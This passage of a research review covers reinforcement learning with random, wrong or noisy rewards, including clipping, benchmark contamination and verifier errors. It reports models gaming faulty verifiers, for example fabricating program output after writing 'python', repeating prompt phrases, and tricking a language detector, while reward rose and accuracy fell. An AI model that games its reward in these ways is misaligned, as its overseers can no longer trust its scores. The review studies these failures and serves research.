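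Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress on those harder questions, and its score moved like a random walk. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the 7B model's gains even on the easier training set. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from random rewards when it is already strong relative to its training questions. They also found that models that started near 70% trained more smoothly than models that started near 50%, whose scores swung widely. The original experiment started at 49.4%, so a single run from that starting point, good or bad, is weak evidence.

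## Why did random rewards help some models?

Shao and colleagues showed that when rewards are assigned by coin flip, the basic GRPO update averages to zero. Random rewards therefore can't help a model just because most of its rewarded answers are right. Most of the answers that GRPO pushes down are right too, so the effects cancel. The same cancellation applies to anything else the model tends to do.

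Any gain must therefore have another source. Researchers have proposed a bias in the training algorithm, memorized test questions, the strength of the starting model, and luck that some models are more likely to benefit from.

### How clipping can favor likely tokens

After each round of answers, the model is updated eight times. Clipping limits how far these updates can move it from the version that wrote the answers. For each token, the algorithm compares the current probability with the probability when the answer was written. Under the usual limit, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20% in a rewarded answer, or fallen by more than 20% in an unrewarded one.

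A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 therefore loses its upward push once it reaches 0.024. It may still drift a little higher as other tokens change, because the rule does not cap the probability itself. For a token that starts at 0.85, the threshold would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the upward push.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while it stays within its range. Outside that range, clipping upsets the balance. When a rare token that started at 0.02 climbs past 0.024, the rewarded answers stop pushing it up but the unrewarded ones still push it down, so it tends to fall back. Below 0.016, only the upward pushes remain. A token at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 but no upper limit, so clipping can help it rise and never makes it fall. Shao and colleagues argue that over many rounds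 this shifts probability toward whatever the model already does most. In their runs, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

### A habit worth strengthening

Doing more of what it usually does helps a model only if its usual approach is a good one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often tackles a mathematics question by writing a short Python program and then predicting what it would print, without running it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model coded the distance formula, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13.

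Before training, the model wrote code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With most reward rules, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With coin-flip rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards it also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

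More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If code had gone from 65.0% to 95.6% of answers while each style kept its old accuracy, the score would have risen by about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. The rest must come from better answers within each style, or from questions where switching to code helped more than the averages suggest. Averaged over the reward rules, questions where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

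Shao and colleagues also increased the model's use of code directly. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" pushed code use above 99% within 20 steps and helped at least as much.

When an answer also had to contain no Python to earn a reward, the format rule stopped helping, but the wrong-answer rule raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. So training can bring out useful habits other than writing code. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding answers in which no string appeared more than ten times also raised their scores.

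This account also explains why some other models did not benefit. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers but got 21.0% of those right, compared with 40.0% of its other answers, so strengthening that habit would lower its accuracy. The format and wrong-answer rules each lowered its score when used alone, but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when combined with the ban on Python. The Llama models wrote no code at all, so they had no coding habit to strengthen.

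### Does the gain depend on clipping?

If clipping is the reason random rewards work, they should stop working without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping's effect in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted the clipping rule from the training code. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per round. Clipping has no effect on that update because the model has not yet changed. None of the three sets produced a reliable gain, and consistent with that, code use did not rise as it had with clipping. But the one-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change, and the few runs that did well by chance were ones with the rule deleted.

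Chen and colleagues reject the clipping explanation, partly because their own runs without clipping often improved. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From that rate, they calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction made by clipping.

The calculation is less decisive than it sounds, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With coin-flip rewards, the ordinary part of the update points a different way each time, so over n updates it accumulates only in proportion to √n. A correction that always favored likely tokens would accumulate in proportion to n. If it were 17 times smaller, it would catch up after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, within the length of the original run. Real corrections will not be so consistent in direction, so this shows only that a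 small correction could still matter, not that clipping causes the gain.

The two teams do agree that clipping makes the model more predictable when rewards are random. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations and low when it nearly always writes the same thing. With coin-flip rewards, entropy fell steadily when clipping was on and rose when it was off, which fits the token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured. But scores improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so a model doesn't have to become more predictable to improve. In one run on harder questions, entropy fell but the model settled on a worse approach, so becoming more predictable isn't enough to raise scores either.

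### Test questions the model had already seen

*Spurious Rewards* treats the gain as a sign of hidden reasoning ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes it mainly to contamination. Its researchers gave models the first 60% of each test question and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
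|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only that first part. This would be hard to do unless its training data included the questions. That explanation also fits the AIME results, where coin-flip rewards helped with the 2024 questions but did little for the 2025 ones.

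The model's starting score of only 49.4% seems low if it had memorized so many questions. Part of the reason is the chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had not learned to work with the template, so it scored much lower with the template than without it. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the template and returning to the score it could already reach without it.

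The researchers then combined random numbers into long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps each and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Coin flips and the wrong-answer rule produced at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. An inverted reward quickly ruined the model's performance.

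This is good evidence that coin flips don't improve mathematical ability in general, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how close the answer came, because the model almost never got every decimal right. That score carried more information than the usual 1 or 0. Long decimal calculations are also a different skill from competition mathematics, and the model got worse at them as the number of steps grew. Coin flips may have failed because the model had no strong habit to bring out, rather than because it had no memorized answers.

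Some of what the model learned in pretraining also seems to fall between memorized answers and general skill. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorized answers alone can't explain. But when they put the same questions in a different story, it stopped using code. It may have learned a method together with its usual kind of wording.

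Contamination and clipping can also work together. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses clipping to explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. The tokens of a memorized answer start with high probabilities, so clipping doesn't limit how far they can rise. The correct answers to ten-step problems, by contrast, typically had a probability of about 0.5, which gives a clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers argue that random updates rarely leave this range, so clipping does almost nothing to raise the probability of these answers.

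### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. As the model trained on the wrong-answer rule, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a sign that the model formed a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. However, perplexity on the answers would also fall if the model had become better at solving the problems.

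A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and several of their measurements suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20. They also restored part of the weights in those layers of the trained model to their values before training. Accuracy on questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% on the same questions, so this removed 12 of the 20 percentage points that training had added. The same change had no effect on LiveMathBench.

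This result is less convincing because of how they chose the leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but any question the model improved on would meet that criterion, whatever the cause. It is also unclear how the original model could score 78% on questions selected because it had failed them, unless the two evaluations used different settings. One of the two benchmarks they treated as contaminated was Minerva Math, where the completion test had found almost no memorized questions.

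A more selective experiment better indicates how much of the gain depends on this shortcut. Yan and colleagues built a detector for prompts that seemed to trigger recall and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those prompts only. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer during training. Reducing the neurons' activity made the model fail 19 of the 128. The detector flagged no prompts in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so those scores stayed the same.

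That ties about 15% of the gains to the proposed shortcut. The other 109 questions may depend on memory in some way that the intervention missed, or on real ability. Even Yan and colleagues do not attribute every gain to memory. The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest it was formatting its answers better or using abilities it already had.

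### Why stronger models train more steadily

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because a distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B also improved with coin-flip rewards. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, since they report that both its base model and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500. But they also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated as well, did not make similar gains. So contamination doesn't guarantee a gain, though it may still have contributed to the gains that occurred.

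Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. With correct marking, the rewards of the right answers exceed the group average by a combined total of

n(G − n)/G

When rewards are accurate, the correct answers in a group of 16 have a total advantage (reward minus the group average) of 4 if half of the answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Coin-flip rewards remove all of this advantage on average, so a stronger model has less to lose. The loss also varies less from group to group, with a variance of 1 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. This fits the smoother training of the models that started with higher scores.

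The formula explains why training becomes steadier, but not why scores rise. At every level of accuracy, the average loss equals the entire useful signal, so the average push is zero. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that gets two of 16 answers right should train as steadily as one that gets 14 right. Chen and colleagues add that for stronger models, less of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones. That is a reason to expect random rewards to harm stronger models less, but any improvement must still come from something else.

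### The same answers and the same coin flips

If a model's benefit from random rewards depends on the quality of its answers, two models that train on the same answers with the same rewards should benefit about equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, a phase that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. Each snapshot wrote a set of answers to computer-generated arithmetic word problems, and both snapshots then trained on each set with the same coin-flip rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

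| Source of the answers | Snapshot trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from both sets of answers, so the answers can't be all that matters. But the headline score of 80.0% comes from the best of 16 runs. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The later snapshot's gains from its own answers depend less on a single run, since they still average about 11.7 points without the best one.

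The average gain estimates what a developer could expect from a single run. The best score shows that some sequence of random updates can take the model that far, which suggests that the model already nearly had the ability. However, finding the best run requires an answer key, so choosing it brings back some of the information that the coin flips left out. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among N finished runs adds at most log₂N bits, or 4 bits for 16 runs. Even that little information makes the difference here between a score of 80% and one barely above the starting score. The best score also tends to rise as researchers do more runs, even if the average stays the same.

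Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how far and how readily a model can improve under given training conditions. A model's current accuracy is a poor guide to its reachability. Two OLMo snapshots both started at 3.5% accuracy, but when trained with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

OLMo-2 went through three stages in how it responded to rewards, according to experiments that trained snapshots from across its development. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was "dormant", and its average gain was about half a point with either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining it was "receptive". Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. Early in mid-training it became "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

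The evidence for the third stage is uneven. The 26.8-point average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 snapshots from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. The mid-training text also included problems similar to the test problems, so the model had practiced this type of question, though it couldn't have memorized the particular ones in the test.

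### What random updates can bring out

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one set of runs, they kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the entire prompt was random, the score never went above 23%. The model could therefore improve without training on real problems, but only with a cue about what kind of answer to write.

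This suggests that in the lucky runs, the model settled on a way of answering that it already knew. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, and that the model may only have learned to write out its answers more reliably. Their setup also limited answers to 96 tokens, so a run could have raised the model's score just because it happened to make the model more concise. They also cite work by Clay and colleagues, where random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics questions. When the training prompts came from everyday chatbot conversations, its score barely changed on one mathematics test and fell on another.

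Updates that average to zero can still change behavior on average, because equal steps in opposite directions can have effects of different sizes. Suppose a model uses some method in 12% of its answers, which is a log-odds of about −2. Raising the log-odds by 1 brings the method to 27%, and lowering it by 1 brings it to 5%, so the average is 16%. For a method that starts at 88%, the same steps lower the average to 84%. The average can therefore move in either direction, and this effect doesn't favor good methods over bad ones.

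A lucky change can also last because once nearly every answer uses a method, both rewarded and unrewarded answers contain it, so random rewards do little to discourage it. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw runs fluctuate for a while, reach a high score and then stay there.

### Why rewarding wrong answers can help

The wrong-answer rule needs a separate explanation because it consistently pushes the model toward whatever produces one particular wrong answer. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways this could help.

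The first reason is that many of the wrong answers are near misses. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers there are from 5 to 20, including both ends. The answer is 16, but a model that subtracts 5 from 20 will say 15. Rewarding 15 reinforces the mistake, but it also reinforces everything the model did right, such as reading the question, choosing a sensible approach and carrying it through. On a question where that mistake doesn't arise, the same habits lead to the right answer.

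The wrong-answer rule also works partly as a format reward. An answer can match the label only if the model finishes its reasoning and states a result the grading program can read. About a fifth of the untrained model's answers were unreadable, so there was room to improve. The inverted reward used on the fresh arithmetic problems doesn't require a readable answer, since even nonsense counts as wrong. That may help explain why the inverted reward made performance collapse, while the wrong-answer rule only made it unstable.

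The wrong-answer rule can even make a model use its most common method less often. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. Under the wrong-answer rule, which never rewarded a right answer, the model used code less often and its score rose. Amplifying its most common behavior would have had the opposite effect.

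### Where the explanations still conflict

The studies all trace the gains to something the model had already learned, whether a method, a format or the answers themselves. None found that random rewards teach a model which answers are right. Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems. Reachability measures how much a model improves but doesn't identify the mechanism, so it is compatible with several of the other explanations.

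The findings conflict most clearly on clipping, where Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got opposite results with the same model and nearly the same settings. The size of the average gain is also unclear, since many of the most striking figures come from single runs or best runs. A better test would be to train the same model many times, with and without clipping, and report its average score on competition problems written after its release. If the average gain disappeared on the new problems but remained on the old ones, contamination would be the most likely cause. If it remained on both but only with clipping, that would favor the explanation that clipping strengthens a useful habit.

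## Which errors in the signal make a model worse?

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced several kinds of error into a verifier to find out which ones make a model worse. When the verifier rejected half of all right answers at random, a small Qwen model finished training with 84.1% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

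### Planted errors in arithmetic

They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, so they could add any error to the rewards and still track the models' true accuracy. They trained two base models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. The table shows the percentage of 500 further problems that each model solved on a single try.

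| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

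Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the J analysis predicts, although in one case OLMo was still well behind when training stopped. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False negatives do lasting damage only when the model can't avoid them, for example if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

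Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer they wrote. Learning then stopped because all the rewards in a group were equal.

The word "Certainly" also stalled learning but did little other harm. Qwen began its answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. It solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect verifier. But it may not have gained much from training, since the untrained model solved either 20.6% or 53.3% on a single try, depending on how randomly it sampled words.

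When rewarded for the word "python", the models learned to write a program and then make up its output. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637, but one response gave −033.054. Even with 16 tries, Qwen solved only 4.0% of problems. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the same word in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score rose because its programs usually led it to the right answer. The same error in the reward can therefore help one model and harm another, depending on what the model tends to do when it uses the rewarded word.

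### What makes a trigger dangerous

Egashira and colleagues measure the quality of that habit by its "conditional advantage". They score a model's answers with a perfect verifier, compute the advantages, and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose the first and fourth of four answers are right, so the true advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the trigger appears in the first three answers, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.33. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the others.

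They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a different short phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

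The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. Answers containing the second phrase were just as likely to be wrong, but the phrase was half as common. It disappeared as the model learned to give right answers, which seldom contained it. The last two phrases tended to appear in right answers, so they became more common as right answers did. Accuracy stalled once either phrase alone was enough to earn the reward.

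Gupta and Joshi summarize the rule by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. This product separates the two harmful phrases, at about −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify". But it doesn't rank all four correctly, since both phrases with positive products ended with lower accuracy than "let me verify". Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits the results better. Frequency determines whether a harmful habit takes hold, and the sign of the conditional advantage determines whether a common trigger leads to collapse or only to a plateau.

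Both factors depend on the model as well as the verifier. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so the rule that ruined the base models had no effect on it.

A false positive also loses much of its power when it is unreliable. When the verifier accepted only 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", learning was much slower but the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50% they did not exploit the error, and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. The likely reason is that under the original rule, an answer with the word always earned a reward, so getting the sum right added nothing. At 50%, a wrong answer with the word earns 0.5 on average and a right answer earns 1. (Gupta and Joshi attribute this result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on a perfect verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the false positive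 occurs.)

A verifier with a lower error rate before training can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and made it accept them on only one side. The verifier then made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on both sides pushes a model's estimates up and down about equally, while accepting them on only one side pushes the estimates in a single direction.

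These experiments cover one arithmetic task with artificial errors. The pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so it isn't limited to very small ones.

### When the labels are the model's own mistakes

In real datasets, the answer key is often wrong too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys whose errors came from the model's own mistakes. They started from the labels Shao and colleagues had used for their wrong-answer rule and found that 16.4% of these "wrong" labels were unusable, mainly because they were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the right answer in a different form.

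After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong labels. Accuracy fell steadily as the share grew. It was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With every label wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded just for putting something in the answer box. Given several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than it had before training.

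The training reward suggested the opposite. It was 149% higher with wrong labels than right ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers and could easily learn to give them more often.

A wrong label, unlike a random error, is the same every time its question comes up, so J stays negative for that question however accurate the rest of the key is. Zhu and Kang tried a method that corrects rewards for known error rates. Even when given the true rates, it didn't reliably help, and neither did four other variants of GRPO.

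They conclude that the earlier evidence of robustness to noise is invalid. That conclusion is too broad, because mislabeled data can't explain the gains from coin-flip rewards, which used no labels. They also used a learning rate ten times that of Shao and colleagues, so the training setup may account for some of the difference. Still, training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points in their runs, compared with 5.0 in the original experiment.

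Tolerance for this error varies by model and task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes experiments in which each wrong label was the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse when 50% of the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on problems about networks (graphs). The Llama models learned the wrong labels nearly as fast as the right ones.

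A wrong label should matter less if the model never gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels "inactive" and those the model can produce "active". Under GRPO, an inactive label gives every answer a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. But when Zhu and Kang replaced every label with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Answers that match the random labels by chance might be the cause, since a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, but nobody has tested this.

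Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people had made in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Tests that pass broken programs

Some systematic errors do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, which let some broken programs through. Another project has since added about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with either the original tests or the added ones, keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data.

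The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On problems outside the training set, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. The small difference is reassuring but not conclusive, because the training was short, neither version improved by more than about three points, and a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of the gain.

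Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward but failed the added tests, and 47.57% of the programs were definitely wrong. In most of the other cases, the added tests were at fault. The 95% interval for the share of wrong programs is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the bugs cluster in a few problems. Zhang's first count was 68.84%, and it fell as further checks found more faulty tests.

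Rewarding bugs did little damage because a correct program and a broken one earn the same reward when both pass, so GRPO doesn't favor either. Training pushes the model entirely toward bugs only when every passing program in a group is broken, which happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed. The untrained model was also already making the same mistakes. Training didn't increase their share of the rewards, even when Zhang trained two other small models for twice as long, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

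The bugs also differed from one problem to the next, so no single trick earned rewards on all of them. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find such a trick, and Zhang makes no claim about models larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Rewarding the majority vote

A model can also provide its own labels, as in the majority-vote rule that Shao and colleagues used. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the vote as the model learned and trained it directly on test questions, without using the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. That model had probably seen some of those questions before, but other models improved too. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

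At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question, and the most common one appears twice, so it becomes the label. The two matching answers wrongly earn a reward of 1, but the other eight correctly earn 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and argue that it makes the training signal reliable even when the vote is wrong.

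This defense is weaker than it sounds, since the share of right rewards can be high just because most answers are wrong and most rewards are zero. In this example, the two matching answers get an advantage of +2 and the other eight get −0.5, so the update still pushes the model toward a wrong answer. If one of those eight answers had been right, seven of the ten rewards would still be right, but J would be 0 − 2/9 ≈ −0.22.

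The more useful signal comes from questions where the vote is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its wrong answers are widely scattered, the vote still produces the correct label, and every reward is correct. As the model improves, the vote is right on more questions, so the labels improve too. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 20 points higher after training than its majority vote had before. The gains were smaller on harder questions, where the model started with less relevant knowledge.

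The same feedback can also strengthen mistakes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this feedback with the penalty formula from earlier, in which a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by up to e^(1/β) in each round. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the votes could reach 64%, 83% and then 93% in three rounds. Actual training moves more slowly, but in the same direction. If the majority answer doesn't change, the model's probability of giving it approaches 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

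He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems in this way. At first it kept up with a model trained on correct labels. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because the reward measured only how much its answers agreed with each other. They tuned the training settings extensively, but even the most stable ones led to collapse by around 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

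The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but its accuracy declined with 512 or more. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. They suggest that the model learned the wrong answers to those few problems without changing its general behavior much.

An average score can hide the damage for a while. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer. In Gupta and Joshi's account of its results, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average scores stayed level or rose. The scores could hold up because the models became more consistent on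 the problems they could still solve.

### How far the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion from 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger do gradual or limited damage. Differences in the type of error explain most of the apparent contradictions between studies. For example, Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random and found that models could tolerate it, whereas Zhu and Kang used labels that were wrong every time.

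The boundary between the last two groups is less clear. Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong labels as errors the model can't exploit, but the model earned far more reward by repeating its mistakes. A better distinction may be whether one habit, such as writing "python" or agreeing with oneself, earns reward across many questions. A wrong answer key or a leaky test rewards a different mistake on each question, so the model has less to generalize from.

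Language models used as judges are a particular concern because they tend to err by accepting answers they should reject. Some approve answers for superficial features, and in several experiments the model being trained found such a feature and came to rely on it. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training changes the answers it has to judge.

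The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results came from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checking the work of AI agents that carry out long tasks.

### What trusted checks can repair

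Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier could undo the damage from a faulty one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to restart learning, though it remained slower. For the "python" error, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier at every second step.

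Even when accuracy recovered, the models usually kept including the trigger alongside the correct sum. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models were learning only from the perfect one. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude the problem was gone, even though the faulty verifier was still accepting every wrong answer.

Outside checks can also stabilize majority voting. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that checks the majority answer with formal proofs and performed as well as training on correct labels. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

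Even fairly inaccurate checks can help, depending on how the developer uses them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses a software tool to correct this. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed the tool's check were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still improved results in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse.

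A model may even be able to check itself if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tried this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit its own errors. The verdicts then recovered, and the model's true accuracy kept rising.

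It also helps to know which tests to check. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts closely predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

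## Are human overseers' mistakes the kind that training forgives?

Training tolerates human mistakes to the extent that they are random and independent from one person to the next. Mistakes do lasting harm when many people share them and a model can learn to predict them. Human overseers make both kinds, so the harm depends on how much of their error they have in common.

Suppose three raters each judge 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

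0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and adding more raters brings it closer to 100%. If the raters instead share a blind spot that covers 20% of the answers, they all get the same answers wrong, and the majority is right 80% of the time no matter how many raters there are.

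Real raters probably fall in between. Suppose they all misjudge the same 10% of answers, and make enough independent mistakes on the rest that each rater is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%. A reward model averages over thousands of ratings in much the same way, so it can learn to ignore the independent mistakes but will learn the ones raters share.

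### How much raters agree

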